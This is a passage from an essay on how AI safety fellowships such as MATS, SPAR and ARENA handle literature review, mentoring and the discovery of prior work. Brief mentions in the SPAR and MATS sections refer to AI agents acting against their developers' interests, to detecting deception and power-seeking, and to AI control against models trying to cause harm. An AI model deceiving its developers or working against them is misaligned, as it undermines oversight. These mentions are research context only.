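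None of the survey questions that ARENA reports is about finding papers, judging whether a result is new or comparing it with earlier results. Participants could have mentioned these skills in response to an open question about the most valuable thing they had gained. ARENA sorted the answers into 39 mentions: 18 of machine learning skills and knowledge, 12 of personal connections, 5 of confidence and 4 of career prospects. Literature search is not a separate category, though the first category could include it. In other comments, some participants in the evaluations week asked for clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines, and choosing a good baseline depends partly on knowing the earlier work.

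Participants learned about current research by talking to people, and many said they learned most about the wider field over lunches and dinners at the shared office. One valued learning what others seemed to consider important, especially as a guide for studying alone later. Such conversations can turn up work that no search would find because it is still unpublished, but they are less likely to turn up a ten-year-old paper from another field.

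### Choosing a project at MATS

MATS has no set exercises. MATS (2026) advises people who want a structured curriculum with clear assignments to consider other programs. Its main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, depending on the season. The autumn 2026 program ran for ten weeks, ending on December 4, and the winter 2027 one will run for twelve, from January 19 to April 10.

Fellows spend the early weeks settling on a project with their mentor and often rethink the first idea. According to MATS (2026), they work 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and finish the project.

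A literature search would help most in this early period, when changing the question is still easy. Whether fellows do one depends largely on them and their mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a trial of the research manager role in which fellows answered four questions every week, about the project's progress, its main bottlenecks, their computing needs and any feedback for their mentor. A fellow could have raised overlap with another paper as a bottleneck, but only if they already knew about the paper.

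The staff also organized five workshops that winter, on preparing for a conference, making research ideas concrete, theories of change, burnout, and evaluating language models. None was on searching the literature. MATS now offers workshops on different parts of the research process, which may include literature search.

Fellows that winter had weekly discussion groups on AI strategy, with assigned readings on questions such as how hard alignment will be. The median fellow went to four of the seven sessions, and just over half would have preferred fewer. Such readings help fellows explain why a project matters, but they are less useful for finding out whether somebody has already done it.

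### The research plan and its rubric

The first formal milestone is a written research plan. MATS's *Program Overview* puts it about one month into the program, while other descriptions put it halfway through. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) contains the full instructions for the summer 2024 fellows, who had to write about two to five pages with these parts:

- a project description of up to 120 characters
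- an abstract of up to 1,000 characters
- a threat model, which is an account of how advanced AI could cause serious harm
- a theory of change, explaining how the project could make that harm less likely, how it might fail and why the fellow chose it
- the planned research activities and outputs
- a brief outline of possible work after the program

There is no part for related work. Fellows could discuss earlier research when they explained why they had chosen the project, but they didn't have to. The scoring rubric had the same emphasis:

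| Part of the plan | Points | What graders looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | Importance, tractability and neglectedness |
| Theory of change | 40 | A believable path to reducing risk, an analysis of what could go wrong, and clear reasoning |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific and realistic plans with a timeline |

Neglectedness is the criterion that comes closest to testing knowledge of prior work, because a fellow has to know roughly who is working on a solution to show that few people are. But it was one of three criteria that shared 20 points, so it was worth less than 7 points out of 100 if graders weighted the three equally. A problem can also be neglected even if somebody has already run the exact experiment the fellow is planning. A fellow who unknowingly proposed to repeat a published study could in principle have scored more than 90.

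The rubric mentions literature reviews once, in a list of possible research activities that also includes training runs and mathematical proofs. In that list, a review is something a fellow might produce during the project, and fellows did not have to do one before starting.

Georgia Tech's thesis proposal and Edinburgh's first-year review are much stricter on this point.

The difference probably comes from the plan's intended readers. MATS modeled it on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on reducing AI risk, so that fellows could reuse the text in grant applications. Funders want to know why a project matters and whether the applicant can finish it. Related-work sections are written for other researchers, who want to know what a project adds to earlier results. MATS also expected the plan to take only 5 to 8 hours, less than 2% of a 12-week program, and did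 not want it to interfere with the research.

Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 wrote about a threat model, a theory of change and a plan, and MATS still described the assignment that way to applicants in 2025. It has since changed the scoring. The last cohort before summer 2026 wrote a "Final Research Plan" with a different and more ambitious rubric, according to MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026). MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) gives that cohort's average score as 2.8, compared with 79.8 for the one before. The 2024 rubric is therefore weaker evidence of what MATS grades now than of what it graded then.

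Rocket and colleagues list the ability to conduct literature reviews among MATS's aims, as part of the "breadth" that fellows should develop. Their summary reports that after the program, fellows rated their breadth of knowledge 1.93 points higher out of 10, but it gives no separate figure for literature reviews. Fellows could have raised their ratings by learning what other organizations work on.

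### The poster and the extension

The second milestone is a presentation at an end-of-program research symposium. Fellows used to give ten-minute talks, but more recently they have presented posters. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, ten projects also got spotlight talks at the August 2025 symposium. Visitors from the local AI safety community attend and can ask how a project differs from a paper they know. A fellow who hears about an important earlier result there can still cite it in the paper, but has no time left in the main program to run a new comparison.

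About 75% of fellows continue their work in a 6-to-12-month extension. MATS decides who gets one based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. In recent cohorts, it accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. If both figures hold for the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply.

MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time that fellows spend in the program. Out of every 100 fellows in the three-month main program, 75 continue. If they all stay for six more months, the main program accounts for 300 months of work and the extension for 450, or 60% of the total, matching MATS's estimate. If they all stay for twelve, the extension's share rises to 75%. A quarter of fellows therefore train for three months, and the rest train for 9 to 15 months.

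The extension matters for how fellows learn to use prior work because they do much of their writing then. Rocket and colleagues expected fellows to turn their projects into publications during this period, and a conference paper needs a related-work section even if the research plan didn't. Anonymous reviewers then assess the paper, as they would a doctoral student's.

The extension offers less guidance. MATS reports that its spring 2024 extension had "little to no formal structure" and that conference deadlines often served as milestones. The extension started on April 1, and the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was May 22. A fellow aiming for it had just over seven weeks to finish the experiments and write the paper. With so little time, fellows may be tempted to leave the related-work section until the end, when a missing baseline is hard to add.

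### Ready-made projects at SPAR

At SPAR, mentors propose projects, SPAR publishes the ones it accepts, and applicants choose which to apply for. The spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16. It had 137 projects and drew about 1,500 applications. An organizer expected it to be the only round until the fall. Participants, whom SPAR calls mentees, work 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising and can take on as many mentees as they want.

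The project descriptions can save mentees a lot of searching. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, propose to detect deception and power-seeking from a model's internal activity before the model acts. They name their method, representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns that represent concepts inside a network, and their starting point, Anthropic's research on agents that act against their developers' interests. This gives a mentee search terms and a seed paper for citation chaining from the first day. In the short description, Song and Sun do not specify which existing detectors the new one should beat.

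Descriptions like this are informative enough that Garg could use the public lists of four programs, including MATS and SPAR, to analyze which research themes their mentors were backing in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. A mentee choosing among 137 of them also gets a quick overview of what people in the field are working on. This is useful background, but it covers planned work rather than existing literature.

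SPAR requires mentees to submit regular written reports. According to SPAR's *Mentor* (2025), the 2025 reports included a compulsory one halfway through and another at the end, meant to give both mentor and mentee a "legible" output. A final report is a natural place for a related-work section, but SPAR's descriptions of the program don't require one.

The round ends with Demo Day, a virtual conference where mentees present posters and short talks and compete for prizes. SPAR announced more than 90 projects and a career fair for the December 2025 Demo Day. As at the MATS symposium, mentees may hear about work they missed, and they may get to use it, since many mentees and mentors keep working after the round officially ends. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* says most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. Co-authorship doesn't show who wrote the related-work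 section, and on a team project it could easily have been the mentor.

### How much time a literature review would take

Suppose a careful literature review for one project takes 60 hours. The researcher spends 10 hours screening 200 abstracts at three minutes each, 40 hours reading 20 papers closely at two hours each, and 10 hours comparing them with the planned work and writing up the differences. These numbers are guesses for a researcher who gets little help from AI tools. Suppose also that full-time researchers work 40 hours a week, and that doctoral students and fellows on an extension work 46 weeks a year.

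| Program | Calculation | Total hours | Share taken by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, smallest commitment | 13 weeks × 5 hours | 65 | 92% |
| SPAR, largest commitment | 13 weeks × 20 hours | 260 | 23% |
| MATS, 10 weeks | 10 × 40 | 400 | 15% |
| MATS, 12 weeks | 12 × 40 | 480 | 12.5% |
| MATS, 12 weeks and a 6-month extension | 480 + 23 × 40 | 1,400 | 4.3% |
| MATS, 12 weeks and a 12-month extension | 480 + 46 × 40 | 2,320 | 2.6% |
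| Four-year doctorate | 4 × 46 × 40 | 7,360 | 0.8% |

ARENA is missing from the table because its staff schedule most of the participants' hours. The capstone week has at most 40 hours, so a 60-hour review would not fit.

The review would leave a SPAR mentee on the smallest commitment five hours in total for the research itself. Four mentees working five hours a week would have 260 hours between them, and if they split the review, it would again take 23% of their time. But each of them would then read only five of the 20 papers, and someone would still have to combine what they found.

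The table makes the doctorate look better than it should, because a doctoral student usually writes several papers and each one needs a review. With five papers in four years, the student has 1,472 hours for each, before subtracting courses and teaching. A MATS fellow who works on a single project through a six-month extension has about the same amount of time, 1,400 hours. But the fellow may go through the whole process only once, while the student goes through it five times and probably gets faster and better each time.

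The number of hours a researcher has before committing to a question also matters. At Edinburgh, the first literature review is due after four months at the earliest. By then a student has worked about 613 hours, and a 60-hour review would have taken 10% of them. A MATS fellow whose plan is due after one month has worked 160 hours, and the same review would have taken 38%. Fellows who work with Anthropic's mentors have to commit even sooner. They hear project pitches at the start and get about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. A 60-hour review takes a week and a half of full-time work, so they could not finish one in time, let alone one for each project they were considering.

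### When the mentor has already scoped the project

One could object that these figures include work the participant doesn't have to do. A mentor who proposes a project has usually worked in the area and read its main papers. The mentor may be able to say in a minute whether anyone has tried an idea, while a newcomer could search for a day and still be unsure.

How much this helps depends on which part of the review the mentor takes over. A complete list of the 20 relevant papers would save the 10 hours of searching and screening, but the remaining 50 hours would still take up 10% of a 12-week MATS program and 77% of the smallest SPAR commitment. The mentor would save participants much more time by also identifying the five papers that need close reading and summarizing the others. Reading would then take 10 hours and the whole review 20, or 4% of the MATS program and 31% of the SPAR commitment.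 Without the mentor's help, the review takes 12.5% of the MATS program. To take the same share of the smallest SPAR commitment, it would have to shrink to about 8 hours, so the mentor would have to take over 86% of it.

So the objection is strong, especially at MATS, if the mentor has already done the search, but that varies. In the autumn 2026 program, the mentors of a project on cybersecurity benchmarks planned to set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. Several others planned to offer a short list of projects or choose one with the fellow. One biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude, welcomed ideas the mentor had never considered, and offered strategic advice instead of hands-on help with machine learning. A fellow who has just come up with an idea needs most of the 60 hours, because nobody has searched the literature for it yet.

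SPAR gives mentors three signs that a project proposal may be suitable: it fits into three months at 5 to 20 hours a week, it has a clear theory of change for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and it belongs to one of the program's subject areas. A mentor could meet all three without checking whether the result already exists, though many surely do check because they want to publish.

Even a conscientious mentor is likely to search for prior work using their own community's terms, and a fellow has little reason to suspect that an expert's list has gaps. A newcomer from another field might do better by recognizing the problem under the name that field uses.

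The objection also concerns the project more than the training. A paper is just as good if the mentor found all the references, but the fellow has then practiced close reading and positioning but not search, much like an ARENA participant. This matters more for someone who wants to lead projects than for someone who will join a team with experienced colleagues. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy during the extension, when they may have to find the literature for a new question themselves.

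Finally, a mentor's search goes out of date. SPAR mentors had to submit their proposals for the spring 2026 round by December 5, 2025, ten weeks before the research began and 23 weeks before it ended. A mentee can catch many of the papers published after the deadline by checking every week or two which new papers cite the seed paper. This takes minutes, so it fits even into a five-hour week.

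## Mentors and the reading habits they pass on

A mentor influences how a newcomer uses earlier research at several points in a project. The choice of question probably has the widest effect, because the mentor's wording usually becomes the newcomer's search terms. A fellow who is given a project on "reward models" will start in that literature and may never think to search for evaluation metrics. Later the mentor may name papers to read, say whether a result is new, and comment on the draft.

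At each of these points, the mentor can supply the answer or teach the fellow how to find it. Telling a fellow that somebody ran the same experiment in 2023 can save weeks of work. If the mentor also explains which search would have found the paper, the fellow may not need to ask next time. A mentor editing a draft can insert a missing citation, or ask the fellow to name the closest earlier result and explain how the new work differs.

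Mentors are short of time, and giving newcomers the relevant papers is quicker than teaching them to find papers themselves. Nanda's 2025 guide for newcomers calls a good mentor an "interface to the literature", who points out relevant papers, standard baselines and common metrics that the newcomer hasn't learned yet. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, tells applicants in MATS's *Summer 2026* that steering a project is somewhat easier than teaching someone from scratch to execute quickly. Conmy is talking about running experiments, but a busy mentor has the same reason to hand over a reading list.

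In one of Nanda's exercises for learning a mentor's judgment, the newcomer writes down questions before each meeting, predicts the mentor's answers, and then asks about any that differ from the predictions. A fellow could learn to search in a similar way, by compiling a reading list and comparing it with the mentor's. Suppose the mentor knows 20 relevant papers and the fellow finds 15, 12 of which are on the mentor's list. Together they have 23 papers, so the fellow has found at most 65% of the relevant papers and the mentor knows at most 87%. The two can then work out which search terms would have found the eight papers the fellow missed, and the mentor has three new papers to read.

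### Who the mentors are

MATS's pool of mentors has grown much faster than its cohorts. According to MATS, it had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors in summer 2024 and 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, and it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The number of fellows per mentor fell from about 2.3 to 1.2. Fellows don't necessarily get twice as much attention, because many mentors now share projects. In the largest group of summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations could pitch projects to the same fellows.

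There seems to be no published breakdown of these mentors by employer, doctorate and publication venue. The table below gives a rough one for six recent mentors, based mainly on what MATS has posted about them. It records whether a mentor has a doctorate only if the mentor has mentioned having or lacking one, or holds a job that normally requires one. It lists a venue only if a known paper or post appeared there.

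| Mentor | Employer | Doctorate | Known venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | No | Forums, conferences and workshops |
| Arthur Conmy | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Roger Grosse | Anthropic, and associate professor | Yes, judging by the post | Unknown |
| Nina Panickssery | Anthropic | Unknown | ACL, an NLP conference |
| Deger Turan | Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Unknown | Unknown |
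| Abram Demski | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Four of the six work at AI companies, but the six are not a random sample and may not all have mentored in the same cohort. Because it is unknown whether four of them have doctorates, the share who do could be anything from one in six to five in six. The entries for Conmy and Grosse come from MATS's *Arthur Conmy* and *Roger Grosse*. *Roger Grosse* also lists an h-index of 57, which means that 57 of Grosse's papers have at least 57 citations each. This shows that other researchers use Grosse's work, but it doesn't show where the work was published.

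A mentor's doctorate may also be in a distant field. One mentor in the MATS directory has a PhD in chemistry and has mentored for several fellowships, including SPAR. Such a mentor has years of practice with a scientific literature, but not with the one on language models. Most mentors' public profiles do not show whether "forum-native" accurately describes them.

### How MATS and SPAR choose mentors

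MATS has more would-be mentors than it can use. For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but there was room for only about 80 fellows. To find outside advisors to rate the applicants, the staff listed about 100 candidates, invited about 30 and got 12, who came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

MATS's advisors rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows each should get, and noted their own confidence and any conflicts of interest. Most advisors rated only applicants in areas they knew. The median application got four ratings, and all but one got at least three. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more and took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors shared some biases. For returning mentors, ratings from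 research managers and earlier fellows also affected how many fellows they got.

| Research area | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Share accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency (the theory of agents and how they interact) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

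Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Its seven mentors took 18 fellows, or about 2.6 each, compared with 1.3 in governance. These seven mentors therefore chose the starting literature for nearly a quarter of the cohort.

MATS wanted information on mentor applicants' mentoring ability as well as their research. Its account of the selection process doesn't mention whether applicants teach fellows to search the literature, which an advisor would have trouble judging from an application. Advisors who rate people in their own area can probably tell whether an applicant knows that area's main papers, but they are less likely to notice if the applicant has never read the main papers in a neighboring field.

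MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust" in which staff select advisors, who select mentors, who select fellows. When MATS published this account, a commenter objected that summary statistics about anonymous advisors were not enough to check it. MATS replied that anonymity produced more honest ratings, as in peer review. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great track record. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors, and the other two asked to stay anonymous.

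The ten include Nanda, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow in winter 2022–23, so at least one former fellow has helped choose mentors for later ones. He also did a PhD in machine learning, so former fellows like him may have learned their reading habits outside MATS.

SPAR has a lower bar for mentors, typically looking for research experience that matches that of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar". Senior graduate students, postdocs, professors and professionals can propose any project within SPAR's subject areas. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing research, and undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional cases. For the fall 2025 round, SPAR did not require mentoring experience and promised guidance to new mentors.

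The limit on junior mentors' projects makes sense, because people are most likely to know the literature on a question they have just worked on. It also means their mentees start from papers the mentors may have received from their own mentors a few months earlier.

### A month of basics, then projects

Nanda's guide is the most detailed published advice from an alignment mentor on how much to read, and it may have influenced many people beyond Nanda's own fellows. Nanda advises newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, which include coding a small transformer, learning a handful of techniques and getting a rough picture of the field. They should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop most projects at the end of a sprint, continuing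 only those that are going very well.

Reading continues throughout, but in small amounts. Nanda recommends skimming most papers, with help from a language model, and putting a lot of effort into a few. Newcomers should read at least one paper in full, summarize it, and be able to explain why it exists and what problem it addresses. Nanda considers spending months reading before writing any code a common mistake among academic types.

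Part of the reasoning is that people learn a skill faster if they soon find out whether they did it well. A newcomer who writes an experiment knows within minutes or hours whether it runs. Judging which experiment to do next takes weeks to learn, and coming up with good research ideas takes months. Nanda counts deep knowledge of the literature among the slower skills and advises people to start with the faster ones. At first, they can manage without the slower skills by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

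The other reason is that working on a project gives a reader context. Someone in the middle of a project knows which gaps in their knowledge are holding them up, and Nanda thinks it is fine to stop for half a day to fill one. Readers also get more from papers whose methods they have tried. A newcomer who has trained a probe will understand why the choice of labels mattered so much in the Othello work.

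The guide treats prior work as necessary. Researchers can use it at every stage to find ideas, techniques to borrow, alternative explanations to rule out, and the baselines that readers will expect. Early projects don't have to be new, since their purpose is practice, but from the sprint stage on Nanda wants people to check whether someone has already done the work. Nanda also suggests reading a paper's introduction, stopping to predict its methods and results, and then checking the predictions against the rest of the paper. This gives quick feedback on a skill that takes a long time to develop, although it trains judgment about experiments more than the ability to find papers.

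The main risk of reading little is picking one of the outdated topics that the guide warns about. One is studying tiny models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as Nanda did in some earlier work. Another is finding circuits, the components of a model that perform a particular task, as in the paper on indirect object identification that ARENA participants replicate. Nanda still recommends learning the technique, but thinks that just finding another circuit is no longer enough for a new contribution.

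A newcomer can follow a good course, replicate a famous result, extend it competently and still produce something that few researchers need. More reading would help only if it included recent work and criticism of the original approach. A reading list that ends with the famous papers would make the problem worse. A mentor who follows the field can correct the mistake in one conversation, which may be why the advice to replicate and extend famous results works better for people who have a mentor.

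### Mentors who want more preparation

Other advisors agree with Nanda about practice. *AGI safety career advice*, a LessWrong post, recommends that every alignment researcher eventually learn the field's main ideas. But it advises most people who have chosen the career and are not yet machine learning researchers to start by learning to do experiments, partly by replicating papers.

In *Scholars Before Researchers*, the education researchers Boote and Beile, who scored doctoral dissertations, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that students have to understand their field's literature before they can do significant research in it, because otherwise they cannot know what earlier researchers found, how strong the evidence was or what remains to be done. The University of Edinburgh's early literature review follows similar reasoning.

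Some MATS mentors also want fellows to arrive with more background. One summer 2026 stream focused on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It was looking for fellows with solid programming skills and, ideally, earlier research experience or familiarity with the control literature and tools. Applicants who had read the main papers would have had an advantage, and less to catch up on during the program of about three months.

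Demski, who led a stream on the theory of trustworthy agents, instead judged applicants roughly by their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, and warned that good mathematicians without philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are worth proving. Such work may involve no experiments, so Nanda's argument from fast feedback applies much less. A theorist can check a proof in an afternoon but may need to know decades of philosophical work to tell whether its assumptions are interesting.

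Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between fields. Nanda writes about a young experimental field in which a small model and a rented processor are enough to test an idea. Boote and Beile write about education, where a study can take a year and is hard to repeat if the researcher finds a flaw. Reading for 60 hours beforehand makes little sense if a failed project would waste only three days, but it is worthwhile if failure would waste a whole fellowship. By that logic, a fellow should search the literature most carefully just before committing to a long project, whatever they did in the first month.

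None of these authors tested their advice by comparing newcomers who read first with newcomers who experimented first. Nanda has seen many fellows succeed, but they had been selected and had a mentor. Boote and Beile showed that many dissertations had weak literature reviews, but not that more reading would have improved the research.

### Fellowship mentors and doctoral supervisors

Fellows and doctoral students may get similar amounts of supervision each week, but doctoral students get much more in total. Assuming an hour a week and 46 working weeks a year, a fellow on a 12-week program gets 12 hours, a fellow who continues for another year gets about 58, and a student on a four-year doctorate gets 184.

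An hour a week with a mentor is only the minimum at MATS, which warns that mentors vary considerably. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that does theoretical work, often get two or three hours a week, according to MATS. They typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning what those researchers do, and some have several mentors. One biosecurity mentor planned two half-hour meetings a week. For a project with an academic group that models pandemics, a postdoc or doctoral student would give weekly feedback alongside the main mentor, much as in a university lab.

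Doctoral students also have committees with a formal duty to examine their work. Fellows usually have a research manager and may have co-mentors, but MATS acknowledges that its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety. A research manager can ask whether a fellow has looked for earlier work but may not be able to tell whether the fellow missed any.

New researchers also learn from their peers. In a university lab, a first-year student may sit beside a fourth-year student who has already read the papers and had a submission rejected for overlooking one. Most of a fellow's peers, by contrast, started on the same day as the fellow. The median fellow in winter 2024–25 was due to share a mentor with two others. Fellows do come from many backgrounds, though. MATS accepts people from fields including physics, economics and biology. A former linguist in the cohort may recognize a problem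 that everyone in a specialized lab would miss.

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argues for doctorates partly because the field needs people who can develop and evaluate new ideas and teach others to do so. Gleave notes that professors in top departments often have more than ten years of research experience. Students also hear from other professors and students, and gradually learn to look at a project in several ways and to disagree with their supervisor. Hearing from these people should help with blind spots if they read different literatures. Gleave accepts that students learn much less among mediocre researchers, so the choice of department matters a great deal.

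Nanda, who has no PhD, reaches a compatible conclusion later in the guide, arguing that differences between individual supervisors matter more than the difference between academia and industry. The most famous supervisors tend to have the least time, so applicants should speak privately with a supervisor's current students before accepting a place. Nanda also expects the experience of a fellowship to vary wildly with the mentor. To learn how a supervisor teaches students to use prior work, applicants could ask whether the supervisor reads drafts closely and whether students find their own papers to read.

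### From one cohort to the next

Former fellows already teach new ones. MATS gives the example of Panickssery, who worked with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several SPAR and MATS cohorts. Joseph Bloom worked with Nanda at MATS, later mentored at another program, LASR, and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Hubinger mentored four of the 13 former fellows whom MATS quotes on its homepage. MATS presumably chose the 13 as success stories, so the share of all fellows he mentored may be much lower.

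Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, or about one in nine of the 527 researchers MATS had trained by 2026, if MATS counts them the same way. Nanda's influence also reaches other groups. Applicants to Nanda's stream go through an exploration phase, and most don't continue to the research phase. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that five people who did only the exploration phase of the summer 2025 program found other MATS mentors as a result. Conmy planned to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda could not take on.

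Fellows can become mentors very quickly. MATS held its summer 2025 symposium on August 22, and SPAR's next round began on September 15, so a fellow who had applied to SPAR by its July deadline could in principle have started mentoring 24 days after presenting a poster. In academia, people usually finish a doctorate, and often a postdoc, before supervising doctoral students as the main advisor.

A simple model shows why it matters whether mentors teach people to search. Suppose that 100 papers bear on a topic and the mentor knows *k* of them. The mentor passes on a share *p* of those, and the newcomer finds a share *s* of all the others without help. The newcomer then knows

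*pk* + *s*(100 − *pk*)

papers and becomes the next mentor. The table assumes that the first mentor knows 60 papers and that every mentor passes on 80% of what they know.

| Share newcomers find themselves | First mentor | After one generation | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 53 | 48 | 45 | 36 |
| 30% | 60 | 64 | 66 | 67 | 68 |

In this model, if newcomers rarely search, each generation knows less than the one before, even when every mentor shares references generously. If they search reasonably well, they make up for what their mentors leave out. How much later generations know in the long run does not depend on how much the first mentor knew. The model's numbers are invented, and real newcomers learn from several people. The model also assumes that all papers are equally easy to find, but people who inherit one community's vocabulary will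 keep missing the same papers.

With a new generation every year, the decline in the first row would take three years. Fast turnover would spread a correction just as quickly, for instance if one influential mentor began assigning NLP papers.

Mentors who learned the field on forums pass on their blind spots only if they miss relevant work, their fellows rely on them for references, and nobody else fills the gaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe described a divide between NLP and the newer interpretability community, which is some evidence for the first condition. But Gehrmann found a comparable gap between two fields with plenty of academics, so learning the field on a forum can't be the only cause.

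The second assumption is plausible for a three-month program, but nobody seems to have measured it. The third fails in some cases. Panickssery's fellowship led to a paper on steering a language model through its activations, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL in 2024. ACL is an NLP conference, so its reviewers could have noticed missing NLP citations relatively easily. The Othello project is another example, since the co-written paper traced an idea further back into NLP research than Nanda's post did. The published record doesn't show whether a co-author, a reviewer or Nanda made that change.

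Reference lists could provide a better test. Researchers would have specialists list the relevant papers on one topic from several communities, then check which of these were missing from the references in fellows' papers, their own mentors' earlier papers, and other mentors' earlier papers on that topic. If fellows' omissions matched those of their own mentors much more often than those of other mentors, that would suggest that mentors pass on their reading habits. But fellows choose mentors whose interests they share, so the researchers would also need to know what each fellow had read before the program, which a questionnaire on the first day could record.

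## Missed prior work on forums and in peer-reviewed papers

When a newcomer and a mentor both miss an earlier result, or knowingly leave it out, someone else may still notice. Forum readers can add the reference in a comment once the post is public. Conference reviewers expect a related-work section and can object to gaps in it before the paper is published.

The refusal experiment that Nanda uses as an example of clear positioning went through both checks. It was a MATS project from the winter of 2023–24, and *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024) presented it on the forums as a preview of a paper. The post at first had no related-work section, even though the team had two supervisors and thanked two other people for conversations and review. A reader then alleged that it duplicated one section of an earlier paper on representation engineering. Arditi (2024) replied for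 the team that they had studied that section before writing and concluded that their own findings were different. The reader later edited the comment to ask for a citation, and Arditi called the request highly reasonable. The team wrote a related-work section citing the earlier paper and many others.

Arditi's team made these edits on April 29, 2024, and the full paper was out by June 18, so the complaint came early enough to be useful. The team had already read the earlier paper, so the complaint corrected how they positioned their work rather than how they searched for prior work. Another reader thought it unfair to disguise an accusation of duplicate work as a request for a citation. The distinction matters because authors can fix a missing citation with a sentence, but have to give up the claim if the work is a duplicate.

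### Comments and conference reviews

Forum comments arrive quickly, but only if the right people see the post. According to the Alignment Journal, a few informally reviewed pieces attract deep scrutiny, while all but the most popular often get no thorough expert review. In one comment, a researcher advised an author, as a good reviewer would, to explain how the experiment differs from the earlier one it follows and to compare the numbers with previous results. The researcher had found the post late because it had so few upvotes.

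A conference assigns reviewers even to unpopular papers. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of knowing about a missing paper and mentioning it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 49%. If each reader of a forum post has only a 1% chance, 20 readers will catch the omission 18% of the time and 200 readers 87% of the time. With 67 or more readers, the forum is more likely than the conference to catch it.

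These percentages are invented, and the calculation is valid only if readers are independent. If they all learned the same vocabulary, 200 readers may be no better than 20 at spotting missed prior work. The same applies to conference reviewers.

Forums and peer review also reward authors differently. One forum commenter argued that academics have to build on existing work to get published, whereas alignment researchers on the forums prefer to invent their own formalisms, which is more fun and earns more upvotes. The commenter thought the field would have understood agents and predictive systems several years sooner if people had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work.

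The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, attribute their reviews and have them write an abstract that synthesizes their assessment. Having to summarize a paper in public gives reviewers a good reason to find out what is new in it, but it isn't yet clear whether they will catch more omissions. In the comments on an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, one reader questioned the need for a journal, arguing that existing outlets already allow robust peer review and that preprints and conferences let researchers build on each other's work faster.

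### Superposition and entanglement

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published the best-known complaint about missed prior work in alignment in early 2023. Casper argued that AI safety researchers working on interpretability were a small, closely connected group that had reinvented, reframed or renamed several older ideas. Casper had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much, and thought this advice led to blind spots. In a survey Casper co-wrote, only four of the 21 subsections consisted largely of this group's work. That count measures how many of the survey's topics the group worked on, not the quality of the work.

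Casper's longest example is about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. Chris Olah and colleagues described such neurons in 2017 and used both terms in 2020. But Bengio and colleagues had written about "entangled" representations in 2012, and many researchers had since worked on disentangling them. In 2016, Arora and colleagues used "polysemous" for words with several meanings and "superposition" for the vectors that represent them.

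A small example shows how far the ideas match. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features as perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. Now suppose the same neurons represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. No rotation can separate these, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can identify the active feature by ignoring negative values. If all three are active at once, they cancel out, so this works only for features that rarely occur together.

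Entanglement covers both situations, while superposition covers only the second. Work by Arora and colleagues is a closer match to superposition than most of the entanglement literature, because they treated an ambiguous word's vector as a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings. Casper also points to a 1989 paper by Thorpe on representing more concepts than there are dimensions.

Casper concedes that Olah's group seemed to know the entanglement literature. The group's 2020 article mentioned it without a citation, and a 2022 paper discussed related work much more thoroughly. Casper was most worried about the loss from two groups studying the same problem under different names.

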